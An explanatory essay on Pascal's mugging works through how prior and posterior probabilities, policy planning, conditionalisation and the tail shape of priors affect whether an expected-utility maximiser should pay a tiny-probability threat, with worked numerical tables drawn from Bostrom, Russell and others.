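# Prior and posterior probability in deciding how to respond to tiny-probability threats

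## What is a tiny-probability threat, and where do prior and posterior enter?

A tiny-probability threat is a claim that a huge loss will follow unless you comply, when you think the claim is almost certainly false. Such threats are a problem for the usual method of deciding under uncertainty, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. If the threatened loss is big enough, its probability-weighted size can exceed the loss from complying however little you believe the threat, so anyone who follows the method will comply. The standard thought experiment is Pascal's mugging, in which the stakes are finite and the probability is above zero. The mugger may threaten a loss or offer a reward, and the calculation has the same form either way.

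The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that people sometimes misuse the name for anything with high stakes. The probability must also be very small. Home fire insurance covers a large loss, but house fires are common enough that paying the premium isn't puzzling.

Pascal's mugging takes its name from Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that you should wager on God because the reward, if God exists, is infinite. An infinite reward makes the exact probability irrelevant, provided it is not zero. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate this with someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager on God. The toss gives a half chance of taking up the Wager, and half of an infinite expectation is still infinite, so on paper the toss is as good as wagering outright. The same is true of a one-in-a-million lottery. Likewise, evidence that made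 God's existence a thousand times more probable would not change the expected payoff, provided the probability was not zero before. With finite stakes, such evidence would multiply the expected payoff by a thousand. So whether you use the probability you held before some piece of evidence or the one you hold after it hardly matters in the Wager, but it can matter a great deal in the mugging, where the stakes are finite.

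### Five dollars and 3↑↑↑↑3 lives

The story first appeared in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Yudkowsky grants that this is very improbable. Our world would have to be a simulation, the world that hosts it would have to be able to run computations of any finite size, and the stranger would have to be in touch with someone there. But he argues that the number of lives far outweighs the improbability, however great.

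To see why, you need the notation, which the mathematician Donald Knuth introduced for very large integers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), which is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion levels high. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation. You can state the rule in a few lines and type 3↑↑↑↑3 in a few keystrokes, but nobody could write the number out in full, because even 3↑↑↑3 has far more digits than there are atoms in the known universe.

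Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a decimal point, then as many zeros as would fill the Bible, then a 1. An English Bible has more than three million letters, so this fraction has roughly three million zeros. A tower of only four threes, 3↑↑4, has about 3.6 trillion digits. Multiplying it by the Bible-length fraction removes about three million of those digits, less than one in a million. And 3↑↑4 is tiny compared with 3↑↑↑3, let alone the mugger's number. Ordinary reasons for doubt do not add up to improbability on this scale. A thousand separate reasons to disbelieve the mugger, each dividing the probability by 10¹⁰⁰, would produce a decimal point followed by about a hundred thousand zeros, a small fraction of the number that would fill a Bible.

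Only a probability of roughly 1 divided by 3↑↑↑↑3 would be small enough, and it is not obvious what could justify assigning one. A complexity prior gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its shortest description is, but 3↑↑↑↑3 has a short description, so this prior does not make the probability small enough.

Yudkowsky did not think he should pay. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and that most people would laugh and dismiss the mugger as a philosopher trying to make some quick money. But he could not name the principle behind that reaction. This bothered him because he was thinking of an AI that would carry out the calculation literally, with no instinct to find it absurd. He ended the post by inviting any philosophers reading it to work on the problem.

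### Pascal's wallet

In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) replaced the threat with an offer and the incomprehensible number with one that fits on a line, so readers can follow the arithmetic.

Utility measures how good an outcome is for the agent. To find an option's expected utility, you multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a bet on a fair coin in which you win $10 on heads and pay $1 on tails. If you value each dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 and refusing has an expected utility of 0, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes the bet.

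In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal double the contents of his wallet tomorrow, or ten times the contents if he prefers, in exchange for the wallet tonight. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in a thousand that the man would keep such a promise. The wallet holds 10 livres, so the tenfold offer is worth a tenth of a livre to him, and he declines. The mugger then offers two thousand times the contents. At one chance in a thousand, that would be worth 20 livres, twice what Pascal would give up. But Pascal doubts that the man even has 20,000 livres, and thinks he is much less likely to receive that much than to receive 100. Refusing makes sense as long as he puts the chance of receiving the 20,000 livres below one in two thousand.

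So the mugger stops offering money he may not have and instead claims magical powers that let him grant any finite amount of utility. Pascal says he measures utility in happy days, considers 2,000 of them exactly twice as good as 1,000, and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. (If his utility were bounded, meaning it had an upper limit, the mugger could not raise the value of his offer forever.) Pascal puts the probability that the man has the powers at one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. He puts the probability that the man has them and will also deliver on any promise he makes at one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.

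The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 10¹⁶ happy days would be a fair exchange, since 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1. The mugger offers a hundred times as many days.

| | The mugger delivers (10⁻¹⁶) | The mugger does not deliver | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the wallet | 10¹⁸ − 1 days | −1 day | 100 − 1 = 99 days |
| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

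The expected gain is 100 days, against a loss of one. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics, and there is none, so he hands over the wallet. If something has gone wrong, it is in one of the inputs or in the rule that combines them. The input that matters here is the probability, 10⁻¹⁶, which Pascal estimated when he had heard only part of the conversation.

### How evidence moves a probability

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before receiving a given piece of evidence, and its posterior is the set it holds afterward. The posterior from one piece of evidence then serves as the prior for the next.

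The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American mortality figures, in which J. Doe is chosen at random from the people alive in the United States on January 1, 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans died that year, so the prior probability that Doe died is about 0.9%. If you then learn that Doe was 75 or older, the posterior probability that Doe died is 8.2%, because about 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people in that age group died.

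Conditionalisation is the rule for getting from the first figure to the second. Your new probability is your old probability conditional on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the rule in two steps. First, you set the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, which here rules out everybody under 75. Then you multiply the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to one. Multiplying cannot raise a probability that started at zero, which is one reason the mugger takes care to get Pascal to admit that the mugger's story might be true.

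Bayes' rule does the same work in a form that suits very small probabilities better. It uses odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Among those who died in 2000, 57% were 75 or older, compared with only about 5.6% of those who survived the year, so the ratio is a little over 10. Multiplying Doe's prior odds of dying, about 0.0088, by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 0.089, which is a probability of 8.2%, as before. For a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁶, the odds and the probability are practically the same, so the likelihood ratio just multiplies the probability.

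Bostrom's mugger claims only that his word should count "a least a little bit" in his favour, but it could count for much more. The likelihood ratio compares how probable his speech is if he has magical powers with how probable it is if he doesn't. Any liar could make the speech, but very few people without powers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ordinary stranger in a million would make Pascal this offer, and that one real magician in ten would. The speech is then 100,000 times more probable from a magician. Pascal can still be nearly certain that the man is lying. If his posterior probability that the man has powers is 10⁻¹⁶, his prior was 10⁻²¹.

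### Before the mugger speaks, and after

On those numbers the choice of moment decides what happens to the wallet.

| When Pascal takes the probability | Probability that paying brings 10¹⁸ days | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mugger speaks | 10⁻²¹ | 0.001 − 1, a loss of about one day |
| After the mugger speaks | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 − 1, a gain of 99 days |

In the dialogue itself, Pascal states his probability of 10⁻¹⁶ after the mugger has claimed his powers but before he has named the 10¹⁸ days. The figure is a posterior with respect to the claim and a prior with respect to the size of the offer, and Pascal never goes back to it. He had been more careful about the livres. The size of the promise is still evidence about whether the mugger will keep it, even though he asked for the probability that he would deliver on any promise, however extravagant. A liar can add zeros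 without effort, and if naming so large a number is more typical of liars than of magicians, the probability should fall when Pascal hears it. A fall by a factor of more than 100 would take it below 10⁻¹⁸ and make refusal the better option.

Using the prior does not guarantee that Pascal keeps his wallet, either. Hájek and Jackson give the example of someone in a stadium crowd who has never spoken to you. There is some probability that this person, too, would repay a wallet with an enormous reward. If the prior is 10⁻²¹, you should give them your wallet once the imagined reward exceeds 10²¹ days. They add that the stranger might instead punish you with many days of misery for doing so, and once you admit all such possibilities, it is hard to see what the total would be.

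In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader raised much the same difficulty, asking why paying should make the deaths less likely rather than more likely. Another replied that the mugger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than they would by chance. If the possibilities for and against paying balance before the mugger speaks, his statement may be all that unbalances them. Yudkowsky saw that with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, any difference between the probabilities, however small, outweighs everything else in the calculation.

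An agent can also use the prior and still take account of what the mugger says, by choosing a policy. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey at eight, otherwise leave it". *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story with Pascal telling his friend Arnauld about the mugger, and the two consider how far Pascal can plan to avoid future muggings. If he plans at home, he has only the prior to use, but his plan can include an instruction for the case where a man dressed in black promises him 10¹⁸ happy days. Following that instruction is different from standing in the alley and acting on 10⁻²¹ as though the man had said nothing. The table cannot settle whether the plan that looks best from home would have him pay. Should Pascal respond using the probabilities he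 held before the claim or those he holds after it, and does the choice ever change what he ought to do?

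## Does planning ahead with the prior give a different answer from deciding with the posterior?

Under the usual assumptions, planning ahead with the prior gives the same answer as deciding with the posterior. If Pascal is at home and picks the policy with the highest expected utility on his prior, it prescribes the same action in the alley that he would choose there using his posterior. So if the posterior calculation favours handing over his wallet, the policy he picks at home will also include handing it over.

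### Splitting a plan by what you observe

A possible world is one complete way things might turn out. In one world the stranger is a liar and makes the speech, and in another he is a magician and walks past in silence. To rate a policy beforehand, you work out for each world what you would observe, which act the policy assigns to that observation, and how much utility the act would bring. Then you multiply each utility by the prior probability of its world and add up the results.

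Now sort the worlds into groups, one for each observation e. The prior probability of a world w in group e equals P(e), the probability that you will observe e, times P(w | e), the probability of w given e. Since P(e) is the same for the whole group, you can take it outside the sum. What remains inside is the expected utility of the act, worked out with the probabilities you would hold after observing e. So if the possible observations are e₁, e₂ and so on:

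expected utility of the policy = P(e₁) × (expected utility of its act at e₁, given e₁) + P(e₂) × (expected utility of its act at e₂, given e₂) + …

The act you pick for e₁ appears only in the first term, so you can choose it without considering the other observations. P(e₁) scales that term but doesn't change which act makes it largest. The best policy therefore assigns to each observation the act with the highest expected utility on the posterior. The one exception is an observation with a prior probability of zero, because it adds nothing to the total whatever you plan to do.

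This example reuses the invented numbers from before. The prior probability that a stranger is a magician who keeps his promises is 10⁻²¹. One such magician in ten would offer Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days, and so would one ordinary stranger in a million. For simplicity, we assume that a stranger either makes this offer or says nothing, and that only a stranger who made the offer would reward Pascal. Before Pascal leaves home, the probability that he will meet such a magician and hear the offer is 10⁻²¹ × 0.1 = 10⁻²², and the probability that he will hear it from anyone is very nearly one in a million. He can choose among four policies.

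| Policy | Expected gain, calculated at home (days) |
|---|---|
| Never pay | 0 |
| Pay only if the stranger makes the offer | 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099 |
| Pay only if the stranger says nothing | −0.999999 |
| Pay every stranger | 0.0001 − 1 = −0.9999 |

The second policy has a higher expected value than refusing, both at home and in the alley. In the alley, Pascal's posterior is 10⁻²² ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁶, and paying has an expected gain of 99 days of happiness. Multiplying 99 by the one-in-a-million chance of hearing the offer gives 0.000099 days, the figure in the table. At home, the plan is worth only about eight and a half seconds of happiness, because Pascal will almost certainly never hear the offer.

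The two calculations also agree when the answer is to refuse. Suppose the mugger offers only 10¹⁵ days. In the alley, paying has an expected value of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 days. At home, a plan to pay has an expected value of 0.0000001 − 0.000001 = −0.0000009 days, which is −0.9 days times one in a million. Either way, Pascal should pay only if the offer exceeds 10¹⁶ days.

We calculated earlier that, with a prior of 10⁻²¹, the loss is about one day. This is close to the last row of the table because it is the value of paying a stranger whatever he says.

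### Pascal binds himself

In Russell's dialogue, Arnauld warns his friend Pascal that the mugger belongs to a gang that preys on expected utility maximisers with unbounded utility functions, and that at this rate he will lose another wallet tomorrow. Pascal thinks this is good news, since it means even more expected utility. Arnauld, hoping that planning will protect Pascal, asks whether he would still accept such deals if he planned ahead.

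Pascal doesn't expect his values to change overnight, though his probabilities might. The mugger he met had a pale face and dark eyes, supposedly the marks of an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension". The next one will look different, and Pascal might put the probability that he is honest at 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰. So Pascal makes a plan that covers every appearance a mugger might have, rates it by the expected utilities he assigns now, and commits to following it even if he later changes his mind.

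For each way a mugger might look, Pascal already has a conditional probability p that a mugger who looks like that is honest. When he meets the man, he will update to p and tell him the figure, and the man will offer u days of happy life. The wallet is worth one day, so accepting is better than refusing whenever p × u is greater than 1. If p is 10⁻¹², for example, the mugger has to offer more than a trillion days. Pascal concludes that the best plan is to accept whenever the offer is that large relative to p.

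Binding himself to the plan makes no difference here, because he would never want to break it. Hanany and Klibanoff call this property dynamic consistency, meaning that you still prefer the choices you made in advance for each contingency after updating. They describe it as the main justification for Bayesian updating.

It doesn't follow that paying is sensible. Suppose Pascal met a mugger like the first one every night for a hundred years and paid each time. He would give away about 36,500 wallets, and the probability that even one of them brought the reward would be at most about four in a trillion. Yet the plan has an expected gain of 99 days a night. Anyone who finds paying in the alley absurd should find the plan absurd too, because it uses the same utilities and conditional probabilities. Planning gives Pascal time to think but nothing new to put into the calculation. Arnauld more or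 less accepts this and turns to the mistakes Pascal might make in judging p.

### Why plan to update by conditionalisation?

So far Pascal has reached his posterior by conditionalisation. Brown (1976) argued in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility* that, judged from the prior, no other way of updating would serve an agent better. That would include any way that made Pascal harder to mug.

Brown's agent must choose a rule for updating her probabilities before she gets new evidence. She knows that exactly one proposition on a list is true and that she will learn which one. She will then choose the act with the highest expected utility on her updated probabilities. Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, lets the available acts depend on what the agent learns. This fits Pascal's mugging, because Pascal can accept the mugger's offer only if the mugger makes it.

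*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out the proof line by line, which reverses the earlier algebra. For each possible piece of evidence E, the proof compares the act that conditionalisation leads to with the act that a rival rule leads to. The first act is at least as good on the probabilities conditional on E, because the agent chose it to maximise expected utility on those probabilities. Multiplying both expected utilities by the prior probability of E turns the conditional probabilities back into prior ones. Adding up the results for every E on the list shows that, on the prior, conditionalisation does at least as well as the rival, and strictly better if the rival ever leads to a worse act on evidence that has some chance of turning up.

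Pascal could leave the probability at 10⁻²¹ whatever the stranger says. If the offer is 10¹⁵ days, this makes no difference, because he would also refuse after updating. If the offer is 10¹⁸ days, he refuses a deal that he judged, at home, to be worth taking. If he instead raised the probability to 10⁻¹⁴, he would make the opposite mistake and accept 10¹⁵ days, which he should refuse. Leaving the probability fixed does keep his wallet safe, but if he prefers it for that reason, he is no longer maximising expected utility on his prior.

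Brown's argument may beg the question, because it justifies the update by the same sums of probability times utility that the mugger exploits. Someone who thinks those sums go wrong when utilities are enormous has little reason to trust it. *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace 2006) gives an argument that doesn't rely on happy days. It scores the agent's probabilities by epistemic utility, a measure of how good it is to hold those probabilities given how the world actually is, and proves that under certain conditions conditionalisation is the only rule that maximises the expected score.

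Accuracy is the usual example of such a measure. The Brier score penalises a probability by the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. If you give rain a probability of 0.7, you expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If you became certain of rain, the expected penalty by your current probabilities would be 0.3. Whatever probability you hold, you expect any other to do worse. The accuracy argument needs this property, and with it the proof is nearly the same as Brown's.

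*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* gives a reason, from the philosopher James Joyce, why a score should have this property. Suppose you learn that the objective chance of the mugger delivering is exactly 10⁻¹⁶. Then 10⁻¹⁶ is the only rational probability for you to hold. If you expected another probability to score just as well, the score would let you switch to it. Hájek and others have criticized Joyce's reasoning.

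The Brier penalty for a single claim never exceeds 1, so someone who blames the mugging on unbounded utility can't reject the accuracy argument on that ground. The argument supports conditionalising, but Pascal's expected penalty barely rises even when a mistake about the mugger matters a great deal to his decision. If the correct posterior is 10⁻¹⁶ and he stays at 10⁻²¹, his expected penalty rises by about 10⁻³², while the same error loses him 99 expected days.

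Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, points out that Greaves and Wallace's result requires that the propositions you might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every case, and that you are certain that whatever you learn is true. Either condition can fail. For example, Pascal might learn only that the man made the offer, or that the man made it and was wearing a ring, and those two propositions overlap. Schoenfield shows that to maximise expected accuracy in general, you should conditionalise on the fact that you learned a proposition, which can differ from conditionalising on the proposition itself.

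Suppose all real magicians wear rings, Pascal always notices a ring, and he learns only about the offer. If he conditionalises on the offer, he gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. If he conditionalises on the fact that the offer was all he learned about, he gets zero, because he would have noticed a ring. A policy avoids this conflict if each observation it lists means "this is everything I learned", since exactly one such description will fit.

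### In what sense does the prior fix the response?

Pascal's prior includes a 10⁻²¹ probability that a stranger is a magician. It also includes the probability of each thing the stranger might say, both if he is a magician and if he isn't. Once the stranger speaks, the prior and what he said determine the posterior, which together with Pascal's utilities determines what Pascal should do. In this sense the prior already determines the response, and deciding with the posterior doesn't conflict with it.

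The prior probability of 10⁻²¹ does not by itself determine whether to pay. Suppose a second Pascal agrees with the first about magicians but thinks one ordinary stranger in a thousand would make the offer, where the first Pascal thought one in a million. The mugger's speech multiplies the second Pascal's probability of magic by only 100, to 10⁻¹⁹, so paying for a promise of 10¹⁸ days has an expected value of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. He should refuse, whether he decides after hearing the speech or plans ahead at home. The two men should act differently even though they started with the same probability of magic and heard the same words.

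None of this shows that what Pascal believed yesterday should constrain what he believes tonight. According to *Dynamic rationality*, most philosophers seem to doubt that it should. They think your beliefs should fit your present evidence, and that your past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence. Schwarz (2025) argues in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* that you should instead keep beliefs your earlier evidence supported even if your later evidence no longer supports them, partly because dropping them would foreseeably make your beliefs less accurate.

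In the mugging, the dispute matters if Pascal assesses the man afresh in the alley and arrives at a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, when his probabilities at home implied 10⁻¹⁶. His plan and his choice can then differ, because the algebra guarantees agreement only if he reaches his posterior by conditionalising the prior he planned with. Someone who sides with the majority can still use the algebra by treating the prior as the conditional probabilities Pascal now thinks reasonable, whatever he believed yesterday.

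### What the agreement depends on

The split into separate terms works for an agent with a single prior who maximises expected utility. It can fail for an agent who has a set of priors and uses *minimax*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst expected result over those priors is least bad. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives an example in which the best plan made in advance under minimax ignores what the agent observes.

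Suppose Pascal judges each plan by its worst expected value across a set of priors. He knows that one stranger in ten is a thief, but has no idea how many strangers wear black or whether thieves are more likely to. Lending to an honest man gains him 1 and lending to a thief loses him 5. Before he leaves home, a plan to lend to everyone is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on every prior in his set, and no other plan has a better worst case. Then he meets a man in black. On one of the priors, everyone in black is a thief, so the worst case for lending is now a loss of 5 and he refuses. He would also refuse a man in brown, because of a different prior. His answer changes because at home he evaluates the whole plan on one prior at a time, but once he sees a coat he uses whichever prior is worst for that colour.

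Even with a single prior and expected utility, planning and acting are sure to agree only on four further assumptions:

- Expected utilities are finite. If paying had an infinite expected utility after some speech, multiplying by the small probability of hearing that speech would not reduce it, and the total could no longer tell a careful plan from a reckless one.
- Nobody else's payoff or choice turns on your policy. The algebra takes the probability of meeting a mugger as given. But if muggers leave known refusers alone, a policy of refusing threats can spare you from ever hearing one, a benefit you can't see by looking only at what to do once the threat has come. Counterfactual mugging, in which a stranger rewards you on one result of a coin toss only if you would have paid him on the other, also breaks this assumption.
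- No other agents in your position carry out the same policy. If a mugger approaches a million people who all reason as you do, your policy settles what every one of them does, and a calculation about one wallet may leave out most of the consequences.
- You update without error. Pascal's plan assumes that when he meets a mugger he will see the man's appearance correctly and arrive at the right p. In a dark alley, with probabilities near 10⁻¹⁶, he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand and not know it.

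## How does the shape of the prior limit what evidence can do?

A mugger can name any number he likes. Whether a bigger number helps him depends on the tail of the prior, meaning how fast his victim's prior probability falls as the claimed stakes grow. If the probability falls faster than the stakes rise, a bigger threat gives the victim less reason to pay. If it falls more slowly, the mugger can always name a number big enough to make paying worthwhile.

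Take Yudkowsky's version, where the stranger threatens lives. Let π(N) be the prior probability that a stranger can and will kill exactly N people unless you pay him, and let L be the likelihood ratio of everything he says and does. While the probabilities stay small, your posterior is about L × π(N), so the expected number of lives you save by paying is about

L × π(N) × N

The mugger picks N and can try to raise L by showing you proof. He can't influence π, because you had it before he arrived.

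### Three priors compared

Suppose the number of lives a mugger threatens is always a power of ten, starting at a million. Three people all assign a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to a threat against a million lives, but they disagree about larger threats.

- Anna's prior falls as 1/N². A threat to ten times as many people is a hundred times less probable.
- Ben's prior falls as 1/N. A threat to ten times as many people is ten times less probable.
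- Clara has a complexity prior, which depends on how long it takes to describe the number. She imagines someone hitting keys at random on a keyboard with 100 keys, and gives each N the probability that this person types it in the form 10^6 and then presses Enter. That takes five keystrokes for a million, so the probability is 100⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. It takes six keystrokes for 10^12 and seven for 10^100.

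The table shows the expected number of lives saved by paying when the mugger's behaviour is no evidence (L = 1) and when it makes his story a million times more probable.

| Prior and evidence | N = 10⁶ | N = 10¹² | N = 10¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (1/N²), L = 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁸ |
| Anna (1/N²), L = 10⁶ | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹² |
| Ben (1/N), L = 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Ben (1/N), L = 10⁶ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
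| Clara (description length), L = 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10⁸⁶ |
| Clara (description length), L = 10⁶ | 100 | 10⁶ | 10⁹² |

If the five dollars would otherwise go to a charity and save a thousandth of a life, paying makes sense wherever the entry is above 0.001. With strong evidence, Anna pays to protect a million people but not a trillion, so the mugger is more likely to get her money with a smaller claim. Ben responds only to the evidence, whatever number the mugger claims. Clara pays to protect a trillion people with no evidence, and she would give more if the mugger claimed more lives were at stake.

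When L = 1, Clara would also pay someone who had said nothing to her, as in Hájek and Jackson's stadium example. The forum post *Pascal’s mugging and Bayes* makes this point about any prior that isn't small enough at large N.

A commenter on another post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, proposes a general test in which only the number in the mugger's speech changes. You are vulnerable if probability times utility can exceed any limit as that number grows. By this test, Clara is vulnerable, but Anna and Ben are not. Another commenter there wants the product to shrink to zero as the utilities grow, which happens only with Anna's prior.

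The restriction to powers of ten matters for Ben because nobody can have a prior proportional to 1/N over all the whole numbers. Threats to exactly N people and to exactly N + 1 people exclude each other, so the probabilities for all values of N can't add up to more than one, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* argues from this that any reasonable prior, one that falls steadily as N grows, must fall faster than 1/N, and so must be far below 1/N for a number like 3↑↑↑3.

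That last step doesn't follow. A prior that never rises and has a finite sum must eventually fall far below 1/N, but that might happen well after the number the mugger names. For example, you could spread a thousandth of your probability evenly over every number up to 3↑↑↑3 and put very little above it. A threat to exactly 3↑↑↑3 people would then have an expected toll of 0.001 lives before any evidence, and a likelihood ratio of a million would raise that to about 1,000.

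### Why a complexity prior favours enormous threats

Clara's keyboard is a toy version of Solomonoff induction, which treats hypotheses as computer programs and halves a program's prior probability for every extra bit of length. A program's length does not depend on what it does or how many people it affects.

For most numbers this is harmless. A program that prints a typical hundred-digit number has to contain all hundred digits in some form, which takes about 332 bits. Each bit halves the prior, so 332 bits divide it by about 10¹⁰⁰. The prior for a typical number N therefore falls roughly as 1/N, as Ben's does. It falls much less for numbers with short descriptions. To print 10¹⁰⁰, a program only needs the number 100 and an instruction to raise ten to that power. So one commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* is wrong to say that an Occam-style prior gives at most 1/N to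 any statement involving N. The mugger will naturally use numbers with short descriptions, since he has to be able to say them.

More compact notation makes the problem worse. Each extra bit of program length only halves the prior, but the largest number a program can print grows with its length faster than any computable function, so the product of the two can't stay small.

A commenter under *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* argues that a round number of victims counts against the mugger, because people who make numbers up tend to pick round ones, while the number in a real universe would probably look random. That is a good reason to lower L, but even if liars favoured round numbers by a factor of a billion, Clara's expected lives would only fall from 10⁸⁶ to 10⁷⁷.

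If the mugger instead names an irregular hundred-digit number, the prior for exactly that number is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a liar picking at random from the roughly 10¹⁰⁰ such numbers would be just as unlikely to name this one, whereas an honest mugger would state the true figure. The likelihood ratio is therefore around 10¹⁰⁰ and cancels the small prior, as another commenter there points out. Dismissing the threat requires a reason to think that people who can harm so many are rare, beyond the improbability of the exact number.

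### Two bounds on what evidence can do

The results in this part follow from the rules of probability. They hold for any hypothesis H and any observation e with probability above zero, provided you update by conditionalisation.

H and e can't both be true more often than H is true, so

P(H | e) = P(H and e) / P(e) ≤ P(H) / P(e)

Evidence can multiply a hypothesis's probability by at most 1/P(e), where P(e) is the prior probability of seeing that evidence, so only surprising evidence can raise it by much. Pascal started with a probability of 10⁻²¹ that the man was a magician, and thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of hearing the offer. Hearing it could therefore raise the probability to 10⁻¹⁵ at most. It rose to 10⁻¹⁶, because only one magician in ten would have made the offer.

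*Pascal's mugging and Bayes* uses this bound to estimate how much a mugger's request can raise the probability of the mugger's claim. At a philosophers' event, where someone may well try the mugging on you, the factor could be under 100. Even if only one person in the world had ever thought of the mugging, the factor would be a few billion at most. These estimates treat e as the request alone. If e also includes an irregular hundred-digit number, P(e) is tiny and the bound allows an enormous increase.

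Expectations obey a similar bound. Let X be a stake that can't be negative, such as the number of lives you would save by paying. Your prior expectation is an average over the cases where you observe e and the cases where you don't:

E[X] = P(e) × E[X | e] + P(not e) × E[X | not e]

The last term is zero or more, so E[X | e] ≤ E[X] / P(e). If paying might also cause deaths, X can be negative and the argument no longer holds. E[X] could then be near zero even if the expected gain given e is enormous, because an enormous expected loss without e could offset it.

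### A thin tail stays thin

By the first bound, evidence can't turn a thin tail into a fat one. Let n be the number of zeros in the threatened death toll, starting from one, and suppose your prior for n is 2 × 3⁻ⁿ, so that each further zero makes the threat a third as probable. To leave you with 2⁻ⁿ, where each further zero only halves the probability, an observation e would have to multiply the probability of each n by ½ × (3/2)ⁿ, which grows without limit. But the bound says this factor can't exceed 1/P(e) for any n. If e had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the factor would be too large from n = 36 onward. If e had a chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that would happen from n = 570 onward. Changing the constants in front of 3⁻ⁿ and 2⁻ⁿ changes the n at which the factor becomes too large, but there is always such an n.

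Evidence can still make n = 30 much more probable than it was, or rule out everything above n = 10. It can't raise the whole tail by a factor that keeps growing with n. Similarly, nothing the mugger does can give Anna a prior like Ben's.

The converse also holds. If the ratio of new to old probabilities never exceeds some number B, you can describe an observation that would produce the change. For each n, the probability of the observation given n is that ratio divided by B. According to Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024), the exact conditions under which conditionalisation can explain a change of belief come from work by the mathematicians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell.

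So if you go from 3⁻ⁿ to 2⁻ⁿ, you didn't get there by conditionalising. Perhaps you had never thought about people with magic powers and had to invent a prior on the spot. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* warns that we are bad at inventing priors this way. The mugger's story is one of a vast number of similar stories, most of which we have never heard, and we tend to judge whether we trust the speaker instead of asking how probable the story was to begin with.

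An apparent counterexample from the economics of climate change also depends on the prior. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that uncertainty about the basic structure of the climate system fattens the tail of our predictions, even after Bayesian learning. If you know that a quantity follows a bell curve and you know how wide the curve is, extreme values are extraordinarily improbable. If you don't know the width, you have to average over many possible curves, and the very wide ones can make extreme values far more probable. More data will narrow down the width without ruling out every wide curve. The fat tail comes from the uncertainty about the width that was already in the prior, not from the data.

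The economist Nordhaus responded to Weitzman by looking for evidence about the tail. He used records of the ancient climate to put an upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and two databases of past economic disasters to see how quickly larger disasters become rarer. He concluded that the tail of the disasters did not appear fat enough to produce Weitzman's result. This approach is reasonable for economic collapse because there have been many collapses, but Pascal has no recorded cases in which someone promised 10¹⁸ happy days and was telling the truth.

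### How much a mugger can expect to get

The second bound limits how often you will pay. Let c be the number of lives your money would save elsewhere, and treat all the observations that would persuade you to pay as a single event. Given that event, E[X] is at least c, since otherwise you wouldn't pay. So by the bound,

P(you pay) ≤ E[X] / c

Multiplying by c shows that your expected payment, counted in lives, is at most E[X]. You know this limit before meeting anyone.

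For Anna, the possible threats contribute 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ and so on, or about 0.00011 lives. Five dollars is worth 0.001 lives, so the probability that a given stranger will persuade her to pay is at most about one in nine, and her expected loss is at most 56 cents. A mugger can't raise this bound by talking for longer. The different ways of first reaching a moment when paying is worthwhile exclude each other, so the same bound covers all of them together. The bound assumes that Anna's present expectation is the average of the expectations she might have later. Huttegger shows that a general principle of this kind, called reflection, holds exactly when conditionalisation can account for a whole set of possible posteriors.

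Even so, Pascal still hands over his wallet if he hears the offer. With his original numbers, the expected reward before he left home was 0.0001 days, so the probability that he would be persuaded to give up a wallet worth one day was at most one in ten thousand. The actual probability was one in a million.

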